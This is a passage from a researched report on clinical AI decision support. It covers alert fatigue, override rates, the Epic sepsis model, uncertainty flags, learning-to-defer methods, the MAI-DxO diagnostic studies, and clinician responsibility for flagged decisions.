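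### Why clinicians stop responding

Clinicians might ignore alerts because they have too much work, or because too many of the alerts contain no useful information. More staff would help with the first problem but not the second. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received about 4,200 reminders a year, for things such as vaccinations, and about 970 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders and under 1% of the drug alerts.

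Clinicians with more patients or more visits accepted alerts about as often as their colleagues. But the acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and another 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts because they could not review more than a million alerts by hand.

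Limited time may explain part of the 30% drop in acceptance. Clinicians received a median of 3.2 reminders per visit. If a clinician has time to act on only a fixed number of reminders, an increase from 3.2 to 4.2 lowers her acceptance rate by 24%, even if she reads each one as carefully as before. An extra flag would still compete for the same limited time.

A third possibility is that clinicians get used to any alert, however good. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination was accepted less often after an early peak, possibly because patients were increasingly getting the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule the effect out, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

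Clinicians whose patients had more conditions also accepted fewer reminders, but the difference narrowly lost statistical significance after adjustment for the number of alerts and repeats. Complex patients already set off more alerts, and a complexity flag would add another.

Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* also mentioned irrelevant alerts, time pressure and bad timing. One described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Some participants reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped using them: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". If a survey asks only about fatigue, low scores could therefore mean that staff are ignoring the alerts.

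### Override rates and reasons

The usual measure of alert fatigue is the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, emergency department physicians overrode 64% of about 103,000 alerts. The rate was 57% for the most urgent patients and 69% for the least urgent.

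These rates do not show how many decisions were inappropriate. In one outpatient study in Poly and colleagues' review, clinicians overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but 12% of the kidney ones. Five of the reviewed studies examined harm, and all reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

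A low override rate would not be reassuring either. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reviewed 382 alerts for 20 medications, chosen because physicians often overrode their alerts. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant, but physicians did not override 182, so at least 154 of the alerts they did not override were irrelevant.

The reasons for an override are more informative than the rate. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, written for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, sorted reasons from 30 articles and six organisations into six groups. Here they are applied to a hypothetical recommendation to raise the 78-year-old woman's dose of diuretic:

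| Reason for the override | Example |
|---|---|
| The advice does not apply to the patient | The weight gain that prompted it was a typing error |
| It came in the wrong context | It appeared while the physician was ordering an X-ray |
| The clinician disputes the evidence | The trials behind it excluded people with kidney disease like hers |
| The clinician fears a bad outcome | A higher dose could damage her kidneys |
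| It conflicts with the patient's wishes | She doesn't want to be up all night going to the toilet |
| It is inconvenient or not feasible | The ward can't do the extra blood tests at the weekend |

Overrides of a reliability flag would be harder to judge than overrides of an alert that recommends a specific action, because the flag recommends only independent judgement. A physician who dismisses the flag may have rechecked the case and found the advice sound, or may not have read the flag at all, and the log would show the same click either way. To detect fatigue, a hospital would have to record what the physician did next, such as opening a test result or changing an order.

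### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the developer's figure. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on nearly a fifth of all patients. Since 7% of the stays involved sepsis, only about one in eight patients with alerts had it. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, told MedCity News (2021) that the model added little to ordinary care despite its many alerts.

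Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise. But *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* also found poor results in two county emergency departments, where a random alert would have had similar specificity.

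The number of alerts also changed sharply when the mix of patients changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, although the threshold stayed the same. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the additional alerts may have been for people who were very ill.

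The second version produces fewer false alerts. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions at four health systems in 2026, with thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The original gave 6 to 13 false alerts for each true one, and the second version gave 3 to 7. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

Those ratios count each hospital stay once, but staff receive alerts hour by hour. In the Boston evaluation, the number of false alerts for each true one rose from six to 24 when Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. A reliability flag would need the same check, because a trigger with a tolerable error rate per patient could still fire many times a day.

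### A ward doctor's week

Suppose a ward doctor looks after 20 patients, five days a week, and the system gives one piece of advice per patient per day. If the trigger flags 20% of the advice and one flag in four marks a real error, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the doctor sees 20 flags a week, of which five mark errors and 15 are needless.

A ward with more complex patients would have more flags, and so would a system that advised on several decisions a day:

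| Advice per patient per day | Share flagged | Flags per week | Real errors | Needless flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 | 40% | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 20% | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| 3 | 40% | 120 | 30 | 90 |

If each flag takes two minutes to check, checking would take 40 minutes a week for the 20 flags in the first row and four hours for the 120 in the last. Clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study received about 100 reminders and drug alerts a week. Adding 20 flags would increase that load by a fifth, and adding 120 would more than double it, though the comparison is loose because those clinicians worked in outpatient clinics.

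The check may take longer than two minutes if the hospital also wants it documented. In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) uses the term "verification work" for looking up the data behind a risk score, acknowledging the alert and recording agreement or disagreement, even when the answer was already clear. Modi also cites research by McDonald and colleagues that linked frequent alerts to a heavier perceived workload and more exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate.

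The doctor can't tell which 15 of the week's 20 flags are needless until she checks them. Advice with a one-in-four chance of being wrong is worth checking, and a doctor who checks all 20 flags finds all five errors if she recognises them. But people often respond to a warning about as often as it proves right, a habit psychologists call probability matching. If the doctor checks one flag in four and can't tell in advance which ones matter, she finds about one of the five errors, and most of the trigger's benefit is lost even though it is as accurate as before.

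### Complexity lasts all week

This calculation treats each flag as a new event, which is roughly right for a trigger based on entropy. The 78-year-old's entropy for pneumonia may be high on Monday morning and low by the afternoon, after a scan has shown whether she has it. Her complexity score hardly changes because she has the same three chronic conditions and eleven drugs all week, so a trigger based on it fires at every decision.

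Suppose the same 20 patients stay all week and four of them are over the complexity threshold. Those four produce all 20 of the week's flags, and 16 of the flags (80%) repeat what the doctor learned on Monday. For a typical clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats. After dismissing a reminder, clinicians in that study dismissed 88% of later repeats for the same patient, and after accepting one, they still dismissed 52%.

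Entropy can measure how much less a doctor learns from a flag she can predict. If the trigger flags a fifth of all advice and she cannot predict which, seeing whether a given piece is flagged gives her 0.72 bits of information. If the flag depends only on a list of diagnoses that she saw yesterday, she already knows whether it will appear and gains 0 bits.

Monday's flag is still useful because it warns the clinician to be careful with all advice about this patient. But it can't show her which advice is wrong. If the system gives eight pieces of advice about the patient during the week and two are wrong, all eight carry the same flag.

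### Remedies and their costs

*A Clinical Decision Support System for Post-Surgical Cardiovascular Remote Monitoring* (Pylarinou, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that combines several common remedies for alert fatigue. No hospital has yet deployed it, so the paper offers no evidence that the remedies work. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that tiered alerts, required justifications and suppressing alerts based on a prescriber's past responses have each proved feasible in single-site studies.

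In a tiered alert system, only serious findings interrupt the clinician, and the rest wait on a dashboard. The tier for a reliability flag should depend on how much harm wrong advice could do, so doubt about a blood clot would interrupt the clinician but doubt about a vitamin dose would not. However, the system has to estimate that harm correctly for patients whose cases it may already be getting wrong. If its list of possible diagnoses leaves out a blood clot, it will not rate the case as urgent.

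A cap on the number of alerts a unit can receive protects staff on ordinary days, but it cuts off warnings when patients are sickest. If the 24 hospitals had capped sepsis alerts at their pre-COVID-19 level of about 950 a day, they would have lost around 410 of the 1,360 daily alerts three weeks after the first cases. A cap that kept the most serious alerts would lose fewer important warnings than one that kept the earliest.

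Ancker and colleagues' results instead support showing each flag once and repeating it only when something has changed. In the example above, this would reduce the complexity flags from 20 to 4. However, when Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing the sepsis alert for eight hours after it fired, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. They suspect that early false alarms silenced later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that the same eight-hour rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

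A rule based on events would be safer than one based on the clock. The flag could return when the woman starts a new drug, when an important result changes, or when the system advises on a different kind of decision. The hospital would have to decide which changes count, because counting every new blood result would bring back the daily flag for a patient with daily tests, while counting too few changes would leave the flag off as the woman deteriorates.

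Passive display avoids interruption by leaving the information where clinicians can look it up. It would suit a lasting trait such as complexity, which could appear as a standing note at the top of the chart. But a recent trial suggests that clinicians may not look. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models. The study followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two emergency units, one of which had the tool. The share of clinicians using it fell from 68% to 30%. Poor advice was probably not the reason, since experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as appropriate.

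Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a physician would open SHAKED by 28%. At that rate, a physician with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance after four hours and 10% after eight. Yesil also blames shift fatigue for the fall in use over the whole study, but fatigue doesn't fully explain it, since a tired physician starts the next shift rested. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have found that the tool saved them little time, as patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

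Physicians chose when to open SHAKED, so this was not alert fatigue in the usual sense, but it does show that passive warnings may go unread late in a shift. It also does not contradict Ancker and colleagues' finding about workload, because they counted visits per year and had no data on time pressure. Use of such tools does not always decline. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that uptake rose over three months at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where staff used an AI tool in 47% of consultations overall.

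The most drastic remedy is to withhold doubtful advice without telling the clinician. Pylarinou and colleagues' system would suppress a recommendation when it finds too little closely matching evidence or when the text fails a check against its sources. They prefer this to showing low-confidence alerts because it reserves the clinician's attention for better-supported ones. The hospital could review suppressed recommendations only afterwards, in a planned log. Elsewhere they write that the system would fall back on a probability and a ranked list of interventions, so the clinician might see a number without learning that the explanation for it had failed.

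If the system stays silent when it is uncertain, clinicians avoid needless flags but also lose the warning that the design was meant to give. This would affect unusual patients most, since the evidence contains few close matches for someone with a rare combination of conditions. The loss is smaller where a clinician assesses every patient anyway. *AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (2025) describes a virtual urgent care service that withholds its recommendations when the predicted probability of an emergency referral is intermediate, which is in effect an entropy trigger. The patient still has a video visit with a physician.

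A workable compromise for the 78-year-old would be a standing note about her complexity, with interruptions only when new, potentially harmful advice is in doubt. It is not known whether staff would keep responding to those interruptions, because none of these studies measured fatigue from reliability flags. The existing flag experiments were too short to measure it. Physicians in the traffic-light trial diagnosed six cases, and Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw at most six with a deferral message. A proper test would run for months on real wards, randomly assign some wards to repeated flags and others to flags that return only after a change, and record how often clinicians re-examined the case and corrected an error.

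## Whether the clinician judges complex cases better

A doctor who checks every flag helps her patients only if her own decision is better than the advice. Premise 4 assumes this. But a trigger measures doubt about the advice, not the doctor's ability, and a case that is hard for the model may be hard for doctors too. In Kang and colleagues' sleep study, agreement with the reference scoring was no higher after clinicians reviewed the flagged segments than before.

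Suppose the advice is right for 60 of 100 flagged patients. Handing those patients over to the clinician can add ten correct decisions if she would be right for 70 of them on her own, but it can lose ten if she would be right for only 50. The model, the score and the threshold are the same in both cases, so a hospital can't find out which applies by studying the trigger.

The actual gain or loss is usually smaller, because a clinician who sees advice doesn't have to follow it. Suppose she follows half of it, with no ability to tell good advice from bad, and otherwise decides for herself:

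| Correct decisions in 100 flagged cases | Clinician right 70% of the time alone | Clinician right 50% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Follows all the advice | 60 | 60 |
| Follows half of it | 65 | 55 |
| Decides alone after a handover | 70 | 50 |

A handover now gains or loses five correct decisions. The last row also assumes that the deferral message doesn't affect her judgement. The message may have lowered accuracy by seven percentage points for the treatment decisions in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, where unaided clinicians were right 62% of the time. If it lowered hers by as much, she would have to be right for 67 patients unaided just to match the advice.

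### Microsoft's simulated cases

The most serious evidence against premise 4 comes from a study in *Science*, which Microsoft presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version. The study tested the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which has a language model play a panel of physicians. One member keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses tests. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

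The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each began with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or the AI could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, held the full case file and revealed a finding only in response to a specific request. Another model marked the final diagnosis correct if it would lead to much the same treatment as the published one.

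In the 2026 study, MAI-DxO was right on 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references and on 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The AI therefore led by 33 percentage points on the typical cases and 47 on the complex ones, the opposite of what premise 4 would suggest. But the complex cases were puzzling and often rare, and a patient with many conditions and medications can be complex in a different way.

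These figures are averages, but premise 4 concerns only the flagged cases. The AI was wrong on 20 of every 100 emergency cases. If physicians were right on 47% of those 20, and a perfect trigger handed them only the AI's errors, they would correct about nine and raise the total correct from 80 to 89. So clinicians who are much less accurate than the AI can still improve the overall result. But the physicians might have been wrong on the same 20 cases, and then even a perfect trigger would not improve accuracy.

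The gain disappears quickly if the trigger is imperfect. Suppose it flags 25 of the 100 cases and catches 12 of the 20 errors, a much higher share than the intensive-care trigger caught. The AI's advice is right for the other 13, while physicians with 47% accuracy would be right on about 12 of the 25, so the handover would lose roughly one correct diagnosis. For the handover to help, physicians would have to do better on the flagged cases, which are the hardest for the AI, than on average cases.

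epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes another *Science* study from 2026 with a similar result. It reports that OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on several kinds of diagnostic task, including real emergency department cases, and suggests using such models for second opinions "especially early in care when information is limited". An entropy trigger would tend to withhold advice at that point, because a model with little information should have high entropy.

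Models don't outperform clinicians on every part of diagnosis. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, which found that models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possible diagnoses. For the 78-year-old woman who arrives breathless, that early list determines whether anyone tests for a blood clot.

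### What the simulation leaves out

In the simulation, examining a patient means typing a question. If Adam Hart's patient had been one of the cases, the AI could have learned about her dialysis catheter by asking the Gatekeeper. In Nevada, someone had to look below her collarbone. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, said of older tests that supply all the facts at once, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (quoted in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). Microsoft's test doesn't provide a summary, but the Gatekeeper still has all the facts and answers questions accurately.

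The records also have no gaps. When someone ordered a test that was not in the published case, the Gatekeeper generated a plausible result. Nori and colleagues had good reason for this, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. But real patients have missing tests, delayed results and outdated drug lists.

The main score covers only the diagnosis. A system that named heart failure and pneumonia in the 78-year-old would get full marks without deciding how much diuretic her kidneys could tolerate, or whether she would accept the treatment. Nori and colleagues did estimate the cost of tests, but they acknowledge that a practical system would also have to consider risk, discomfort and delay. None of the patients from the journal was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the researchers could not measure how often the AI would find a disease that wasn't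 there.

The physicians were also at a disadvantage. In the 2025 version, 21 generalists from the US and the UK worked through cases by text chat, spending about 12 minutes on each. They could not use search engines or consult colleagues. Their accuracy averaged 20%, and the best reached 41%. In practice, many would have referred such patients to a specialist. Neither version compared the AI with a team of specialists.

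For these reasons, the scores poorly predict performance on a ward. But they don't support premise 4, because nobody has shown that restoring the missing parts would close the 33-point gap, let alone reverse it.

Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The Express Tribune describes the setting as emergency department waiting rooms. The study could test premise 4 if the researchers also recorded the uncertainty of the system's output for each patient and reported the system's and the physicians' accuracy separately for the high-uncertainty cases.

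### Facts, goals and different mistakes

One argument that clinicians judge complex cases better is that they can get information the software lacks. *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It* (Sengupta and Panda, 2026) describes a chain in which the patient perceives a symptom, the clinician interprets the patient's account, and someone records part of that interpretation. Each step adds noise. Software that works from the record has only what was written down, while a clinician at the bedside can ask what the patient meant.

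One of Nori and colleagues' cases suggests that some of the clinician's advantage comes from being able to talk to the patient, which newer systems can also do. The patient, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO included poisons found in the hospital among the possible causes from the first round and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, though a real one might have denied it, and MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

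The clinician's second advantage is in weighing the patient's goals. Sengupta and Panda point out that patients can often rank their goals but not put numbers on them. A patient may care more about avoiding a stroke than about avoiding a daily pill, but not know whether it matters three times as much or thirty. Many patients also form their preferences only while discussing the choice. Software that needs a numerical weight for each outcome must get that number from somewhere else, and a small change in it can reverse the recommendation.

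*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease, a history of gut bleeding and a small blood clot in the lung. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners because that worked best for patients with similar data. The physician prefers to monitor the patient without drugs, partly because the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding after earlier bad experiences. Guidelines allow either choice.

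In such a case, neither side can be "right" in the way a diagnosis can. Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatment recommendations. That favors the clinician, since the decision depends on what the patient has told the physician, but it also makes premise 4 hard to test. Both papers rely on reasoning and examples, and neither measures how well clinicians weigh patients' goals.

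The third advantage requires only that clinicians and software make different mistakes. This difference is easier to measure, and one branch of machine learning depends on it.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a family of methods that hand a case over when the human is likely to do better, whether or not the model is unsure. The difference from an entropy trigger shows up in two hypothetical patients:

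| | Expected accuracy of advice | Expected accuracy of clinician | Entropy trigger set at 0.8 bits | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough and a borderline X-ray | 55% | 52% | Hands over | Gives advice |
| Possible sepsis in a dialysis patient | 90% | 97% | Gives advice | Hands over |

The X-ray is difficult for everyone, so handing it to a clinician would only add work. The advice about the dialysis patient is usually right, but a clinician who knows how dialysis changes blood tests is right more often.

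Researchers from Google DeepMind and their colleagues published CoDoC, an early medical system of this kind, in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It works alongside an existing AI and uses the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis from each past case to learn the range of scores in which clinicians were more accurate than the AI. It then hands new cases in that range to clinicians.

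On past mammograms from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, while missing the same share of cancers. It also reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it cut false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested. These results show that clinicians and AI made different enough mistakes for combining their decisions to help. But the researchers combined decisions that had already been recorded, so the readers, like those in other simulated teams, never knew that an AI had referred a case to them.

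A single score also limits what CoDoC can learn, since two very different patients may have the same score. *MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) uses more information to route cases of glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. It uses the AI's uncertainty, the quality of the photograph, how unfamiliar the image is, and the shape of the optic nerve head to determine whether to hand the case over and to which of several experts.

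For each expert, the calculation is

Δ = (cost of the expert's errors + cost of the expert's time) − cost of the AI's errors

and a handover is worthwhile when Δ is negative. Suppose a missed case of glaucoma costs 5, a false alarm costs 1 and an expert's time costs 0.2. In a training image from a patient with glaucoma, the AI gives the disease a probability of 0.4, so its expected cost is 5 × 0.6, or 3. If one expert recognised the disease, that expert's cost is only the 0.2 for time, and Δ is −2.8. If another expert missed it, that expert's cost is 5.2, and Δ is +2.2. The AI is equally uncertain both times, but the router learns to send similar images to the first expert and not to the second.

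Zhan also limits how many cases the router can hand over, prevents it from choosing an unavailable expert, and penalises it for sending nearly everything to the same person. These constraints matter on a ward too. Premise 4 might hold for the 78-year-old at noon, when a cardiologist is available, but fail at three in the morning, when the case goes to a tired junior doctor.

Zhan tested 899 images from three collections and reports a substantially lower cost of errors when the AI handed over a moderate share of cases than when it worked alone. However, only one collection, with 336 images, included ophthalmologists' own diagnoses. In another, experts had outlined parts of the optic nerve, and the third had no expert decisions. Zhan filled the gaps with inferred labels, so part of the result depends on estimates of what experts would have decided.

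### Measuring the clinicians

Hospitals face the same shortage of data. To apply either method, they need to know how accurate their clinicians are without AI on the kinds of cases the system would hand over. They may be able to estimate this from records that predate the system. Once clinicians routinely see its advice, hospitals can't tell from recorded decisions what the clinicians would have done alone.

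A study may also have too few cases to show whether clinicians do better than the advice. Suppose the advice is right for 60% of flagged patients and the clinicians for 70%, and their errors are independent. A study would need about 350 flagged cases with confirmed answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the trigger flags a fifth of patients, the study would have to follow about 1,750 patients. Checking five kinds of complex patient separately would take five times as many.

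An average for the whole staff may also hide large differences in experience. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, estimates how accurate an AI must be before novice nurses can safely use it on complex tasks. The model calculates errors as

error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

where reliance is the share of advice that the nurse follows. Reliance rises with task complexity and falls with experience. To keep errors below 10%, the AI would have to be right 89% of the time, and to keep them below 20%, 78% of the time.

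These thresholds have a weak basis. Tajima estimated how reliance depends on accuracy using experiments in which 3,502 online workers predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. Tajima chose the effects of experience and complexity based on theory and earlier research, and describes the results as illustrative.

A bigger problem for premise 4 is that the formula counts an error only when the nurse follows wrong advice. A nurse who ignored all the advice would make no errors, so the formula in effect assumes that clinicians are always right on their own. If a novice would be right 70% of the time unaided, an AI that is right 80% of the time could help her, even though it falls short of the 89% standard. A hospital that withheld the AI's advice until the AI was right 89% of the time might make her decisions worse.

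### Scrutiny, tie-breaks and disagreement

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (*NEJM AI*, 2026) argue that how closely a clinician scrutinizes AI advice should depend on how well the clinician and the AI perform relative to each other. They also dispute that the first Lahore trial demonstrated automation bias. The trial's comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice.

The Microsoft figures show why relative performance matters. Suppose a physician with 36% accuracy follows every diagnosis from a system with 83% accuracy, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, she would replace a correct answer with a wrong one about six times, each of which would count as automation bias, and a wrong answer with a correct one about 53 times. Training her to be more suspicious of the system could easily do more harm than good. If a hospital found a type of case that clinicians diagnosed better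 than the system, the same reasoning would support checking the system's advice more closely in those cases, or leaving them to the clinicians.

Sengupta and Panda argue that clinicians often decide well by making a few simple checks in a fixed order and stopping as soon as one settles the decision. For example, a single danger sign may be enough to admit a patient. They would use more complex AI mainly as a tie-breaker, when the choice is close and more information could change it. This is nearly the reverse of an entropy-triggered override, which would withdraw the AI from many of those same close decisions.

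The two designs conflict less than they seem to, because a close decision doesn't always involve an uncertain prediction. In the earlier blood-clot example, the decision about a scan was closest at a probability of 2%, where entropy is low. Sengupta and Panda would consult the AI there, and an entropy trigger would allow its advice. At 50%, the trigger fires, but the patient clearly needs a scan, so no tie-breaker is needed.

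They do conflict when the probability is unreliable and lies near the point where the decision changes. Advice that is hardly better than chance is then a poor basis for choosing between the options. But both options have similar expected results in these cases, so following the advice should do little harm on average. Much of the benefit would come from finding a test that could settle the question. Sengupta and Panda report no trial of their proposal.

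Pozzi and colleagues see value in disagreement between the clinician and the AI. They reject any general rule that the clinician should defer to the AI, overrule it or ask a second doctor, because both sides may be wrong or each may be partly right. In their blood-clot example, the disagreement could lead the physician to explain why the patient's fear of bleeding outweighs the usual benefit of a full dose, or to realize that it doesn't.

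A simple calculation supports the idea that even doubtful advice contains information. Suppose, for a yes-or-no diagnosis, that the clinician is right for 70% of flagged patients and the AI for 60%, with independent errors:

| In 100 flagged cases | Number of cases | Clinician right | Clinician's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician and AI agree | 54 | 42 | 78% |
| They disagree | 46 | 28 | 61% |

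When the clinician and the AI disagree, she should keep her own answer, since the AI is right in only 18 of those 46 cases. But she can use the disagreement to see where another test or a colleague's opinion would be most useful. A handover hides the disagreement from her. Showing her the AI's advice after she has recorded her own answer would reveal it, although she might then abandon a correct answer.

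If the AI usually makes the same mistakes as the clinician, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. Both could attribute the 78-year-old's breathlessness to heart failure because it is the obvious explanation, and miss the clot.

### Loss of skill

Premise 4 may also become less true over time. In the earlier example with 80% coverage, clinicians have the system's advice for 800 of every 1,000 patients and decide alone only for the hardest 200. They still get some practice with difficult cases, but they may lose the independent practice with ordinary ones that teaches them to recognise an unusual patient.

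A colonoscopy study gives some reason for concern. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for detecting growths in the bowel. The share of examinations that found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. The centres also didn't use an uncertainty trigger to decide which patients the doctors would examine without AI.

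The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth. If a clinician's accuracy on flagged cases fell by the same proportion, it would drop from 70% to about 55%, below the 60% accuracy of the advice in the example at the start of this section. A system that had used her earlier decisions to learn when to defer would keep sending her cases that it now handled better than she did, until someone measured her accuracy again.

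The hospital could keep track of the clinician's accuracy on ordinary cases by asking for her decision before showing her the advice on a random tenth of the unflagged patients, or 80 of the 800 in the example. This would also give her regular practice. For the flagged patients, the system could record its own answer without displaying it, so that the hospital could later compare it with hers on the cases that premise 4 is about.

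## Responsibility for a flagged decision in law and practice

Suppose the system leaves the pneumonia question to the 78-year-old woman's physician, who decides against antibiotics, and she dies of pneumonia. The hospital's log records that the system warned him and that the decision was his, but not that he had the same chart, X-ray and few minutes he would have had without the warning. A flag means that the advice may be wrong but usually adds no information about the patient, so it can shift blame to the clinician without making the decision easier.

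*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. On professional accountability, a 2024 policy from the US Federation of State Medical Boards states that the "physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes this policy and notes that it also accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, though they must still justify their decisions. Under such a rule, the physician remains responsible whether or not the system flags its advice, but a flag changes the evidence of what the physician knew.

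### Whether the clinician can be a failsafe

In *Clinician in the loop* (*BMJ*, May 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued that clinicians cannot serve as the failsafe for AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this assumes clinicians, already at the limits of their time and attention, can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex systems. In their view, the arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

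In their example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious. Accepting the rating may lead to needless and possibly harmful care. Rejecting it means documenting the reasons for skipping a biopsy, reassuring the patient, and risking liability if the tool is right. The extra paperwork and legal risk encourage the endocrinologist to follow the tool.

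An entropy-triggered override could reduce that pressure. If the tool had flagged its rating as doubtful, the record would support the decision to skip the biopsy. But if the tool had given a wrong rating with high confidence, the record would make the endocrinologist's position worse. The trigger also resolves only part of the objection. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 40 of the 90 errors came without a flag, and a clinician acting as failsafe would still have to find them unaided.

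Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which lists four things a clinician needs for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. A flag gives the clinician a little knowledge of the system, but no time, authority or ability to intervene. In Nevada, Adam Hart already knew the fluids were dangerous but lacked authority over the charge nurse.

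Clinicians in the Netherlands described a similar lack of support. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their usual work. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, yet reported limited legal and organisational support for responding to uncertainty or errors. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that a "low confidence" message would still leave such clinicians unsure how to act.

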